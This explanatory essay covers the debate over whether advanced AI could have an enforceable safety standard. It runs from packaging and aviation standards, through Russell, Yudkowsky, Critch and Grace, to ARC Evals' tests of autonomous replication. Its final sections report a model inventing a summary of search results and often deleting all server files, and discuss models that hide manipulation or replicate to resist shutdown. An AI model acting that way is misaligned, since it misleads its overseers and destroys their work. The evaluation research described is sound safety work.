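# The objection that AI governance had no technical safety standard to enforce

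## What an enforceable safety standard needs

A safety standard is a written requirement that sets out what property a product must have, how to test for it and what result counts as passing. Governments rely on such standards for medicines, cars, aircraft, buildings and toys. Most are ex ante rules, which the maker has to meet before building or selling the product, whereas liability law applies after someone has been harmed. Private standards bodies often write the technical detail, and in the European Union a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the law behind it. Since about 2016 researchers have disputed whether anyone could write such a standard for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the dispute is about what a standard has to contain.

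### Five parts of a rule

An inspector needs to know which products a rule covers (its scope), what must be true of them (the property), how to check (the test), what result is good enough (the pass mark) and what happens to a product that falls short (the consequence). The American rule on child-resistant packaging, for example, has all five.

Its scope is a list of household substances and medicines. There are exceptions. For most listed products, a firm may sell one size in ordinary packaging if it labels that size for households without young children, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*. The required property is that most small children cannot open the package. The test protocol in the Federal Register (1995) used 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. Testers gave packages to the children in pairs and let them try for five minutes. If either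 child in a pair had not opened the package, the testers showed the pair how it opens, told them they could use their teeth, and gave them five more minutes. To pass under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), at least 85 percent of the children must be unable to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80 percent must still be unable to open it afterward. With 200 children, that allows 30 to open it before the demonstration and 40 in total. If a package fails, the seller may not use it for the listed substance.

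The Code of Federal Regulations requires 30 percent of the children in each group to be aged 42 to 44 months, 40 percent 45 to 48 months and 30 percent 49 to 51 months. A manufacturer free to choose the children could choose younger ones and pass with a worse cap. Without the pass mark, the same 200 children could still be tested, but nobody would have to act on the result.

### Design, performance and process

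The packaging rule is a performance standard because it prescribes a result and leaves the method to the maker. A design standard prescribes how to build the product. A rule that every new car must have seat belts is a design standard, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at the car. A process standard prescribes steps that a firm must follow and document.

The usual example of a process standard is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), the food safety system described in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). A meat plant lists the hazards at every stage of production, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, monitors the limits, corrects any breach and keeps records. Inspectors check the plan and the records, and may take their own samples. The plant picks its own limits and doesn't need approval for its plan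 in advance.

Coglianese and Lazer also describe when each kind of rule works. Performance standards work where the government can measure the outcome at reasonable cost. Design standards work where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, so that one prescribed method fits them all. Where the outcome is hard to measure and the firms differ, regulators can still use process standards, provided they understand in general terms what they are trying to achieve. Process standards are easier to write but less closely tied to safety. A Massachusetts law they discuss, for example, required firms to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry them out.

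A performance test covers only a few cases, while the rule applies to all of them, so the test also needs a reason to expect untested cases to resemble the tested ones. This requirement is easy to overlook because familiar tests met it long ago. For packaging, the reason is statistical, since the 200 children are a sample of the children who will later handle the bottle. For cars, the reason is physical. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses Newton's second law to explain, in deliberately simplified form, why the result of the American crash test at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) also applies to slower crashes. Force is mass times acceleration, and a slower crash means less deceleration, so a car that protects its occupants at 56 km/h should also protect them at 40 km/h.

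### One in a billion

In aircraft certification, a single pass mark can depend on a great deal of technical knowledge. Under section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules for large airplanes, any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how to comply, defines these terms. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the airplane and the people in or near it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. When engineers quantify this, they use an average probability on the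 order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less.

At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, each catastrophic failure condition would be expected to occur 10⁻⁹ × 10⁷ = 0.01 times a year, or once per century. Less severe conditions have higher limits.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour | Expected events per year at the limit, for each condition |
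|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |

The figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of those came from the airplane's systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all system causes. Checking that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, with a hundred conditions exactly at the limit, would therefore average one catastrophe a year from them.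 The FAA keeps the number because airplanes designed under it have had an acceptable record in service, but cautions that it is not a target for the accident rate.

Nobody can verify such a number by flying, because one airplane would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts the flight tests before certification at perhaps a thousand flights, when the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The paper suggests closing part of this gap by first requiring confidence only in a small fleet's first six months, then counting those months as evidence for the next six. That helps after certification, but engineers still have to rely on calculation before it.

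Aircraft designers start from failure modes, the ways a part can fail. For each function of the airplane, they work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and grade the result by severity. Then they need failure rates. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) gives about one failure per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) as realistic for aircraft hardware, which is ten thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Better components will not close a gap of that size, so designers add a second unit that can do the same job. If a flight lasts four hours and both units work at take-off, each has a 4 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during the flight. The chance that both fail is the product, 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by four hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit.

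The pair passes only if the two failures are independent. Suppose one failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both units at once, such as a lost power supply, a fluid leak or a mistake in a design they share. Both units then fail together about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸), which is ten times the limit, and the second unit reduces the risk far less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. The FAA therefore counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare it is. The calculation also depends on knowing that both units were working at take-off, so engineers have to find out how long a failed backup could go unnoticed.

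This arithmetic does not work for everything on an airplane. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For some evacuation equipment, it could not define scenarios in which an applicant might demonstrate compliance, because evacuations vary too much, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. For systems with complex functions, including much software, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation. The main process standard for aircraft software is DO-178. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains its principle that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Design and process rules thus cover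 what the number cannot, and the FAA does not accept the number alone if experience shows that the failure can happen. The applicant submits an argument with supporting evidence, which engineers in several industries call a safety case.

### Saying what failure would be

All of this presupposes that somebody has decided what counts as a failure. Davidmanheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with a metal rod. Engineers can rate a rod for a given load, at given temperatures, for a given time, and then test it. If it bends beyond the permitted range, it has failed for that application. Davidmanheim argued that language models had nothing like a specification of what the system must and must not do or where people may use it. He concluded that checking such a model for safety was "meaningless", and that releasing one without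 a standard meant releasing an unsafe model.

Readers objected to the strong wording, and they were partly right. One pointed out that the same rod in the same car is just as safe whether or not a standard exists. Another observed that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though there is no standard for bears. A third thought that testers can recognise some kinds of danger when they see them, so if they try hard to provoke dangerous behaviour and fail, that is at least some evidence of safety. Davidmanheim partly conceded and suggested a narrower title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without an idea of what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

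The narrower version seems right, and it is the one that matters for enforcement. Whether a rod will hold is a fact about the rod, but an inspector acts on claims about rods, and a court may have to review the inspector's actions. For that review, "unsafe" needs a definition that both sides could have looked up beforehand.

In the comments, one reader also argued that safety in construction means "doesn't collapse", which engineers can break down into things like the strength of a beam, whereas a system that handles language in full generality could do "all types of harm". Davidmanheim replied that risk models for construction go far beyond collapse and include radon, air quality and the size and accessibility of fire exits. Both have a point. The list of construction risks is much longer than the reader supposed, which suggests that a standard can exist even when the list is long. But people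 could write that list because they know what buildings are for, and a surveyor can measure each item on it, such as the concentration of a gas or the width of a door.

### How a model comes by its behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions for the computer to follow, so when a program misbehaves, someone can read the instructions and look for the line at fault. Developers make large language models differently.

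Developers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The less probability it gave the word that actually came next, the higher a measure called the loss. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

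No one writes a line of code that determines how the model replies to a request for bomb-making instructions. The developers choose the data, the loss function and the ratings, and the model's behaviour comes from the weights that training produces. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their small set of test questions, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model could get a perfect score by refusing whenever that word appears, and would then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real training sets are far larger, so such a crude shortcut is unlikely. But developers can't tell which rule the model has learned from the size of the training set alone, and the rule is not visible in the weights as it would be in a line of code.

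In aviation, DO-178 requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This is not possible for a neural network, which has no explicit lines of code implementing a given requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report on machine learning in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean worked on a substitute for tracing, using a network that detects runways. They recommended checking where the training data came from, whether the data cover the intended conditions of use, whether training is repeatable, and how the finished network performs.

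A runway detector has one task, so its errors are easy to recognize. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the similar example of an AI-assisted car brake, which can be tested in the same way as any other brake, whatever is inside it. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, the term in EU law for models that can do many kinds of task. A brake can be tested by its stopping distance, but nobody has settled on an equivalent measurement for a system with no single intended use, such as a model that people use to draft letters, write code and do research.

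## The objection as alignment researchers stated it, 2016 to 2022

The lack of an agreed measurement mattered most to researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Many of them expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual tasks, and feared that nobody could then stop a system that pursued something else. But several argued that safety laws could not work yet, though they disagreed about what was missing. Stuart Russell thought the field lacked a definition of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought there was no method for achieving it, and Andrew Critch wanted research that would make it politically possible to demand.

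### Russell and the missing definition

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019). According to a Cato Institute review, he concluded in the book that nobody could yet give governments a recommendation they could implement for keeping control of AI systems, mainly because the terms "safe and controllable" had no precise meaning.

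People have a rough idea of what a controllable machine is. It does what they want and stops when they tell it to. But this is hard to write down as a requirement. In a July 2023 statement to the US Senate, which his research center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reproduced in *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell described social media algorithms that companies trained to maximize clicks. The algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarizing societies. They would meet a standard that required every system to pursue the objective its developers gave it, because they pursued theirs very well. But it was the wrong objective, which Russell calls the King Midas problem. If the standard instead required that a system never act against anyone's interests, probably nothing would pass, because people's interests conflict.

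Russell proposed that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. The Cato Institute review lists his three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior. A small calculation shows that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose a household assistant has a plan and assigns a 70 percent probability to its owner liking the result, worth 10 points, and 30 percent to her hating it, worth −10. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it leaves the off switch to the owner, she will let a good plan run and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The assistant therefore does best by leaving her the switch. An assistant that is sure she will like the plan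 loses this advantage, because it expects 10 points whether it goes ahead or leaves her the switch.

That property is precise, and one can prove it if the owner knows what she wants and acts on it. Russell hoped to build "provably beneficial" AI on results of this kind. But the proof concerns a machine with a known goal and known probabilities, and nobody can read either from the weights of a large language model. Russell told the Senate that we don't know what these models' objectives are.

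His objection was therefore temporary. He thought that once the terms had precise meanings, it might be feasible to write safety and controllability into design templates for software. In the meantime he recommended more modest steps, including channels for reporting problems, ways to update software that behaves badly, and professional codes of conduct.

### Yudkowsky and the missing method

Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In September 2021 he answered questions in an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where he works, published an edited transcript on November 11. Most of the other participants stayed anonymous.

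In a conversation transcribed by MIRI, a participant asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or from social difficulties. He answered that it was technical. He expected that if one careful company built AGI, others would follow within three months to two years, and some of them would not be careful. He thought the first company could stop them only with the help of a very powerful AI, and that nobody knew how to align such a system in the time available. Companies could keep their research secret or agree not to race, and security officials could try to persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code would be a disaster. "None of that saves us without technical alignment progress," he wrote. Some commenters on alignment researchers' forums said explicitly that no plausible level of regulation would help without an alignment method to mandate.

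In the chat, AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who took part under his own name, also suggested something close to a draft safety standard, based on mathematical proof. People would write limits on an AI system's behavior in a formal language, and a theorem-proving program would look for a proof that the software stays within them. Such proofs can be hard to find but are easy to check, and Omohundro mentioned a 500-line checker that could quickly verify a library of 38,000 theorems. Governments could eventually mandate hardware that refuses to run AI software until it has checked the proof.

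This is nearly a complete rule. It would cover all software on powerful AI hardware, and a program would run only if a checker found its proof valid. The rule doesn't specify what property the proof must establish, and Yudkowsky asked about exactly that: "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?"

He accepted that one can prove some things about neural networks, such as that the rounding errors in a network's multiplications stay within certain bounds. But rounding errors were not the danger. People wanted a theorem about what the system would try to do in the outside world, and nobody knew how to derive one from statements about billions of unlabeled numbers.

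Omohundro replied with the example of a robot butler that must not leave its owner's premises. Engineers can formally represent the robot's position and the property's boundary, so the theorem has a clear meaning in this case. He wanted to begin with very strict limits on narrow systems and relax them as knowledge grew. But he conceded that he was not sure how to constrain the use of language, and mentioned a recent case in which a Facebook system had labeled a video with a racist term.

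In effect the two were discussing different products. Omohundro's rule could work for the butler, but he had no property to propose for a general-purpose language model, whose harms mostly come through language. He also expected the field to abandon large neural networks fairly soon, and it did not. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2021, which removes a practical obstacle to his plan, but people would still have to work out what to prove.

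Yudkowsky also argued against an inspector relying on tests when proof is out of reach. He expected that if a weak AI were trained to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in some special contexts and then made much more capable, its general grasp of arithmetic would override that training. He predicted the same for a weak system trained not to manipulate people. Manipulation is useful for almost any goal, so a more capable system would start using it again and would also have reason to hide this.

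A crash test result carries over to slower crashes because they are easier cases. AI testers have to reason from easier cases to harder ones, since they can only safely experiment on systems too weak to do great damage. An AI system could also behave better during tests than in use, which a car cannot do. One anonymous participant doubted that a system would follow human requests for a long time and then suddenly switch, and expected attentive developers to see signs beforehand. Neither side could settle this by argument, because it depends on how real systems behave as they become more capable.

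Yudkowsky also worried about who would obey. In a passage from *AGI Ruin* (2022) quoted in Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), he argued that if all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. This problem concerns the reach of a law, so even a country with an excellent safety standard would still have it.

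### Critch and what legislators can ask for

Critch, also an AI researcher, was more hopeful. In November 2020 he published an overview of AI research areas that scored each by how much it might help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He argued that technical research helps most when it prepares for what he called "governance demands". These are social and political pressures to make AI produce or avoid some effect on society, such as a demand that AI be fair or not lead to human extinction.

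Critch argued that laws and professional standards usually have to look technically achievable before anyone will pass them. If the techniques for meeting a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim, deliberately or not, that nobody can meet it and that it is therefore illegitimate. This is harder to claim when the techniques are one year away, and even harder once they exist, though he admitted that companies could still try. A company that meets a demand also provides evidence against competitors who call it impossible. He therefore urged computer scientists to guess what governments would want in 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they were.

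Critch's scores show that he did not consider alignment the whole solution. He rated interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, 8 out of 10 for usefulness against extinction, and gave accountability research the same score. He gave preference learning, which is about teaching a system what a person wants, 1 out of 10. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, and Critch thought the greater danger lay in interactions among many people and many systems. If he was right, a perfect test of whether a model obeys its user would still leave out much of what a safety standard should cover.

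The post also gives a rough idea of how strict the pass mark might have to be. Suppose people perform some operation with AI a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. To be just 55 percent sure that all million go well, they need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. That allows a failure rate of roughly six in ten million. Demonstrating such a rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about five million independent trials without a failure, all under conditions that resemble later use. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe a million times when it was safe a thousand times in a controlled setting and the setting keeps changing.

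### The argument in steps

Combined, the three positions give this argument:

1. An authority can enforce a requirement that AI systems be safe only if it can state the required property and check whether a system has it.
2. Nobody can state precisely what it means for a powerful general-purpose system to be safe.
3. Nobody has a test whose result shows that such a system will be safe in use.
4. Nobody knows how to build such a system so that it is safe.
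5. Governments will not adopt, or will not manage to keep up, a requirement that no developer can meet.

**Conclusion:** governments cannot yet make powerful AI safe by requiring it to be safe.

The conclusion follows from premise 1 together with either 2 or 3, and also from 4 and 5 without the others. A critic therefore has to rebut each of these arguments. A good definition of safety, for instance, would be of limited use if no one could build anything that satisfied it.

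| Version | Premises | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (Russell) | 1 and 2 | A precise meaning for "safe and controllable" |
| Method (Yudkowsky) | 4 and 5, and on testing 1 and 3 | A way to align systems powerful enough to be dangerous |
| Feasibility (Critch) | 5, and 4 for demands that nobody can meet yet | Published techniques that meet the demand |

A law that demands proof of safety is enforceable even if nobody can build a safe system, because the inspector can reject every application. The law then works as a ban. Premise 4 therefore does not show on its own that the law cannot work. That conclusion also requires premise 5, which is a claim about politics. Yudkowsky accepted premise 5 in 2021. In MIRI's transcript, he said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but "Earth was never going to go down that route".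 People who propose halting AI development reject premise 5 and can accept the other premises.

The texts support only a limited claim about how common the objection was. Premise 4 seems to have had wide support. Scott Alexander wrote, in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released in August, that many people in AI safety believed "we don't know how to align AI yet". But he was describing people who took this as a reason to delay advanced AI, and he considered regulation as one way to do that. The same premise therefore led some people to favor regulation and others to oppose it. Grace reports that those around her had usually dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, but cautions that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community. She also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that regulation to slow AGI research would fail because politicians, voters and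 businesses all like research. This is premise 5, but his reason for it doesn't depend on a technical premise. Several prominent people thus endorsed parts of the argument in writing, but this doesn't show that most alignment researchers accepted all of it.

Others had doubts about feasibility for reasons unrelated to alignment. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing might each fail to address the risk it was meant for or conflict with other goals. In the title, "alignment" means the fit between a law and its purpose.

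### Rules that do not require safety itself

The argument's first premise covers only rules that require a system to be safe. Regulators could still write process standards for AI like the one for meat plants, though a firm could follow every step and still sell something dangerous.

Another option is to prohibit particular events, as Russell proposed to the Senate in 2023. According to CHAI's text of his statement, he called for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a kill switch that must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Systems that broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons, would have to be taken off the market.

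Most of these are easier to check than "safe and controllable". An inspector can use a chatbot to see whether it discloses that it is one. A program either has or hasn't copied itself to another machine, although finding the copy may take work. The rule about biological weapons is harder to check, since somebody has to decide how much help is too much and the same chemistry is in textbooks. Still, each rule requires the regulator to define only one way of being unsafe, which is the weaker demand that remained after the debate about the metal rod.

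Russell expected developers to reply that preventing such behavior was too hard for language models. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. He was rejecting premise 5, since he thought a company that cannot meet the requirement should not sell the product. He still held the definition version, though. In his written testimony, included in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he mentioned "severe problems for safety and regulation" from systems whose internal workings nobody understands. He still thought that researchers would eventually develop provably safe AI and that governments could then mandate it. Until then, he said, "we need real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety".

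An ill-informed rule could also do harm. A regulator might mandate an "alignment" procedure that makes nothing safer, diverting companies' effort from finding a better one. Compliance costs could also drive out small safety teams while having little effect on large developers. These risks are larger for rules that prescribe a method than for rules such as Russell's, which leave the method to the company.

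### Grace on slowing down

Katja Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, published her essay in December 2022. She mainly complained of a double standard. People in AI safety had spent a decade and a half on the ambitious project of designing a superhuman machine that would be good for humanity, yet they called it unrealistic to persuade others not to build the dangerous version. Grace thought it was far from obvious that slowing AI down would be harder than alignment, though she did not claim it would be easy. She also thought people had dismissed slowing down after giving it much less thought.

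She also answered the objection that regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. "Obstruction doesn't need discernment," she wrote. She argued that uninformed rules slow industries down every day, usually by accident, and that making a car run badly takes much less knowledge than making it run well.

This seems right as far as it goes, but setting a safety standard is more like making the car run well. A standard is meant to let good products through and stop the others, so the regulator needs the knowledge that Russell and Yudkowsky said was missing. A government that only wants less AI of every kind doesn't need that knowledge, but it will also stop useful and harmless systems.

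Grace counters the idea that governments never restrain a valuable technology by listing cases where they or scientists did, including nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of food. One of her examples is a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence that governments can keep up a restriction with serious downsides for decades, but it reflects poorly on their judgment.

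Part of premise 5 is the fear that a country that restrains itself will lose to one that doesn't. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each player's payoff by 10. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other.

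If your rival holds back, building gives you −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, and holding back gives you 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 45 percent. If your rival builds, holding back gives you −10, through either catastrophe or defeat, and building gives you −1 − 10*p*, which is better if *p* is below 90 percent. Between those two values, each player does best by copying the other. Grace used 50 percent, which is in that range. Two governments in this position could both keep a restriction in force if each was confident that the other would.

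With these payoffs, a lower risk brings the arms race back. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, and at that level both players should build regardless of what the other does. But the payoffs are made up, as she says, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from catastrophe is 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 8 percent. We can't learn from the game whether governments would keep a strict rule, but it does show that premise 5 depends on how dangerous they think AI is, so better evidence of danger could weaken the premise.

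When a participant in MIRI's transcript of the 2021 chat suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what a delay would be for. He thought two years would gain nothing if everyone died at the end of them. Grace answered that a year of delay gives eight billion people another year, during which alignment research continues and politics may change. Her answer is strongest if the missing definition or method is only a few years away. A short delay helps much less if alignment needs many decades, as Yudkowsky feared.

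### Answering and sidestepping

Grace's proposals and most of Russell's would let a government act on AI but would not help it tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which was the original difficulty. A measure *answers* the objection if a system that passes it is likely to be safe, and *sidesteps* the objection if it lets an authority act without good evidence of safety.

Omohundro's proof checker would have answered the objection if anyone had been able to supply the theorem. The right to know that one is talking to a machine sidesteps the objection, because a dangerous system can truthfully disclose that it is a machine. A general slowdown also sidesteps it. Such measures can still be good policy, just as a speed limit saves lives even though the police don't know whether any particular driver is safe.

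An answer to the objection can also be partial. A valid proof that the robot butler cannot leave the premises is good evidence about that danger, but not about what the butler might do in the kitchen. Whether a license answers the objection depends on what the applicant has to show. A license that requires only a form and a fee sidesteps the objection, while one that requires evidence that the system will not cause a particular kind of harm answers it for that harm, to the extent that the evidence is good.

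## Alignment researchers set up organisations to write the tests

In 2022 some alignment researchers began trying to produce evidence of this kind themselves. They started at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization for theoretical alignment research, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to ARC. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and started an evaluations project, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, a repost of the project's own announcements. By July Barnes was asking for help with testing language models, and by September she was recruiting staff. The project took the name ARC Evals.

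### Barnes's plan

Barnes explained the plan in a talk in early 2023. She argued that hardly anyone would set out to wipe out humanity with an AI system. Developers would more likely build a system capable of it because they wrongly believed it was safe, or because they knew about the risk but expected a competitor to build something just as dangerous. A good test would show the mistaken developers that their system was dangerous. If every company also agreed to stop at the same test result, none would have to fear that a competitor was going ahead.

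The plan had six steps:

1. Describe a plausible route by which the next few generations of models could cause a catastrophe.
2. Work out which abilities a model would need for that route. If the route involves a model spreading across the internet, for example, the model must be able to set up a server and install software on it.
3. Test whether the model has those abilities. If it lacks one that the route requires, it cannot take that route.
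4. Agree in advance on thresholds, and on the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches one.
5. Persuade a few friendly companies to sign up.
6. Hand governments the finished standard and ask them to make it mandatory.

Russell had concluded that nobody could yet give governments a rule they could implement. Barnes wanted to write such a rule and have companies using it before lawmakers acted. She thought officials would gladly adopt a finished standard because it would save them work, and that a rule prepared this way was more likely to address the real danger. In 2020, Critch had urged researchers to do much the same.

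The plan also avoids the need for a general definition of a safe AI system by listing routes to catastrophe and identifying, for each one, a necessary ability that the model lacks. This is an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, regardless of its goals or its user's. When Barnes's team tried to get models to do dangerous things, the models attempted the tasks and failed rather than refusing. The team could therefore conclude that a model was harmless in this respect without knowing how to align it.

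An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do great harm, fails once the model becomes capable of it. Barnes expected that testers would one day have to show that a capable model would choose not to do such harm. They would then have to ask whether they had tested it in all the relevant circumstances, and whether it was behaving well only until a better opportunity came. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty, so Barnes's plan only postponed that part of his objection.

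Barnes answered doubts that companies would sign by arguing that a company gives up little by promising to act at a threshold it does not expect to reach soon, and that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. She thought companies hesitated mainly because the measurements were poor and auditors were hard to trust. Her hopes for the result were modest: it might gain about a year, at a time when models would be capable enough to help with alignment research.

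### Could a model copy itself?

The team first tested for autonomous replication. On its early home page, ARC Evals defined this as a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself. Barnes chose it because a model that spreads this way would be hard to shut down, which made replication a stage in many of the routes she considered. She also expected it to appear before some worse abilities, such as rapid self-improvement.

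A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a program that turned the text into actions. The program gave the model a goal and prompted it for the next step. The model could run code on a server, hand part of the job to a new copy of itself, or write down its reasoning. The program carried out the step, returned the result and prompted the model again. If a step could do real harm, the team simulated the outcome. For instance, when a model sent an email, a researcher intercepted it and replied as the recipient.

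Models of the time were far from able to do the whole task, so the team tested them on smaller parts of it, such as writing a phishing message or installing a language model on a new server. One part was to improve the program running the model by adding an indicator of how much of its context window remained. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The team gave this task to text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models.

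It began sensibly by asking a copy of itself to find where the code already dealt with the context window. The copy searched the file and saved the results in its notes, which were blank because nothing matched. It opened the notes to check, wrote that it had found some matches, and passed an invented summary back to the original.

Barnes thought further training might fix this mistake, but the model made too many others. It mixed up the server, the program and its own weights. It lost track of what it was doing in long tasks, and quite often it deleted all the files on the server, including the ones it was running from.

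The team next tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, and Barnes published an account of that work on March 19, 2023. Barnes (2024), in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said that the work was not an audit, though many people had taken it for one. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal say in whether the companies released the models. OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let it train the model further. OpenAI wrote in its own documentation that ARC would need both the final version and the ability to train it to reach a reliable judgment.

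Further training matters because a model may fail a test that it could pass with better tools, better instructions or some practice. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and an inability argument is weak without enough of it. Some evidence suggests that the team had not badly underestimated GPT-4. Before the release, the team forecast how soon the public would get the model to do things the testers had thought impossible. Barnes said in Filan's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that there were fewer such surprises than the team expected, but that she still had no systematic way to rule out a trick that nobody had tried.

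In the same interview, she described the method as a series of steps from the feared harm to a task that testers can run, with something lost at each step. Testers can't let a model commit real crimes, so they build a harmless imitation, which may be easier or harder than the real thing. Other problems also occur in job interviews. An engineer from Anthropic tried one of the harder tasks and scored zero because he or she spent the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work. A model could fail in a similar way, and testers would learn little about its ability.

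### Cost, judgment and trust

Barnes conceded in her talk that the tests were expensive and subjective. Staff had to play the people the model contacted and decide whether it had succeeded. Sometimes they also corrected its mistakes to see how close it was to the threshold. It was close if, for example, it finished the task after three corrections, but not if it then made five new mistakes.

She thought the cost was acceptable, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could spend a few percent of that on finding out whether it is dangerous. She worried more about the subjectivity, because an auditor who liked a company could go easy on it. Her remedy was to write the procedure in enough detail to leave auditors little discretion, but she expected that they would always need some, and that others would have to trust them. The protocol for child-resistant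 packaging requires much less trust because it leaves the testers little to decide.

She also listed dangers that the replication test would miss. A model might help someone make a biological weapon without being able to run a server, or a chatbot might push many of its users toward some view.

"We aren't sure yet whether we'll establish safety standards," ARC Evals wrote on its home page, though it mentioned that companies might one day earn a certificate for following voluntary ones. It also suggested that once a model could replicate, its developer might have to protect it against theft, monitor it for unintended actions, and ensure that it consistently behaved as its users and developers intended. Nobody had a test for that last property, a problem that the inability argument had postponed.

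### METR, Apollo and the government institutes

ARC Evals announced on September 19, 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on December 4 it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's list of announcements. Between those dates, it published an outline for policies that tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do. METR reports that many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. These policies took Barnes's plan as far as its fifth step, but each company wrote its own policy instead of signing a common standard.

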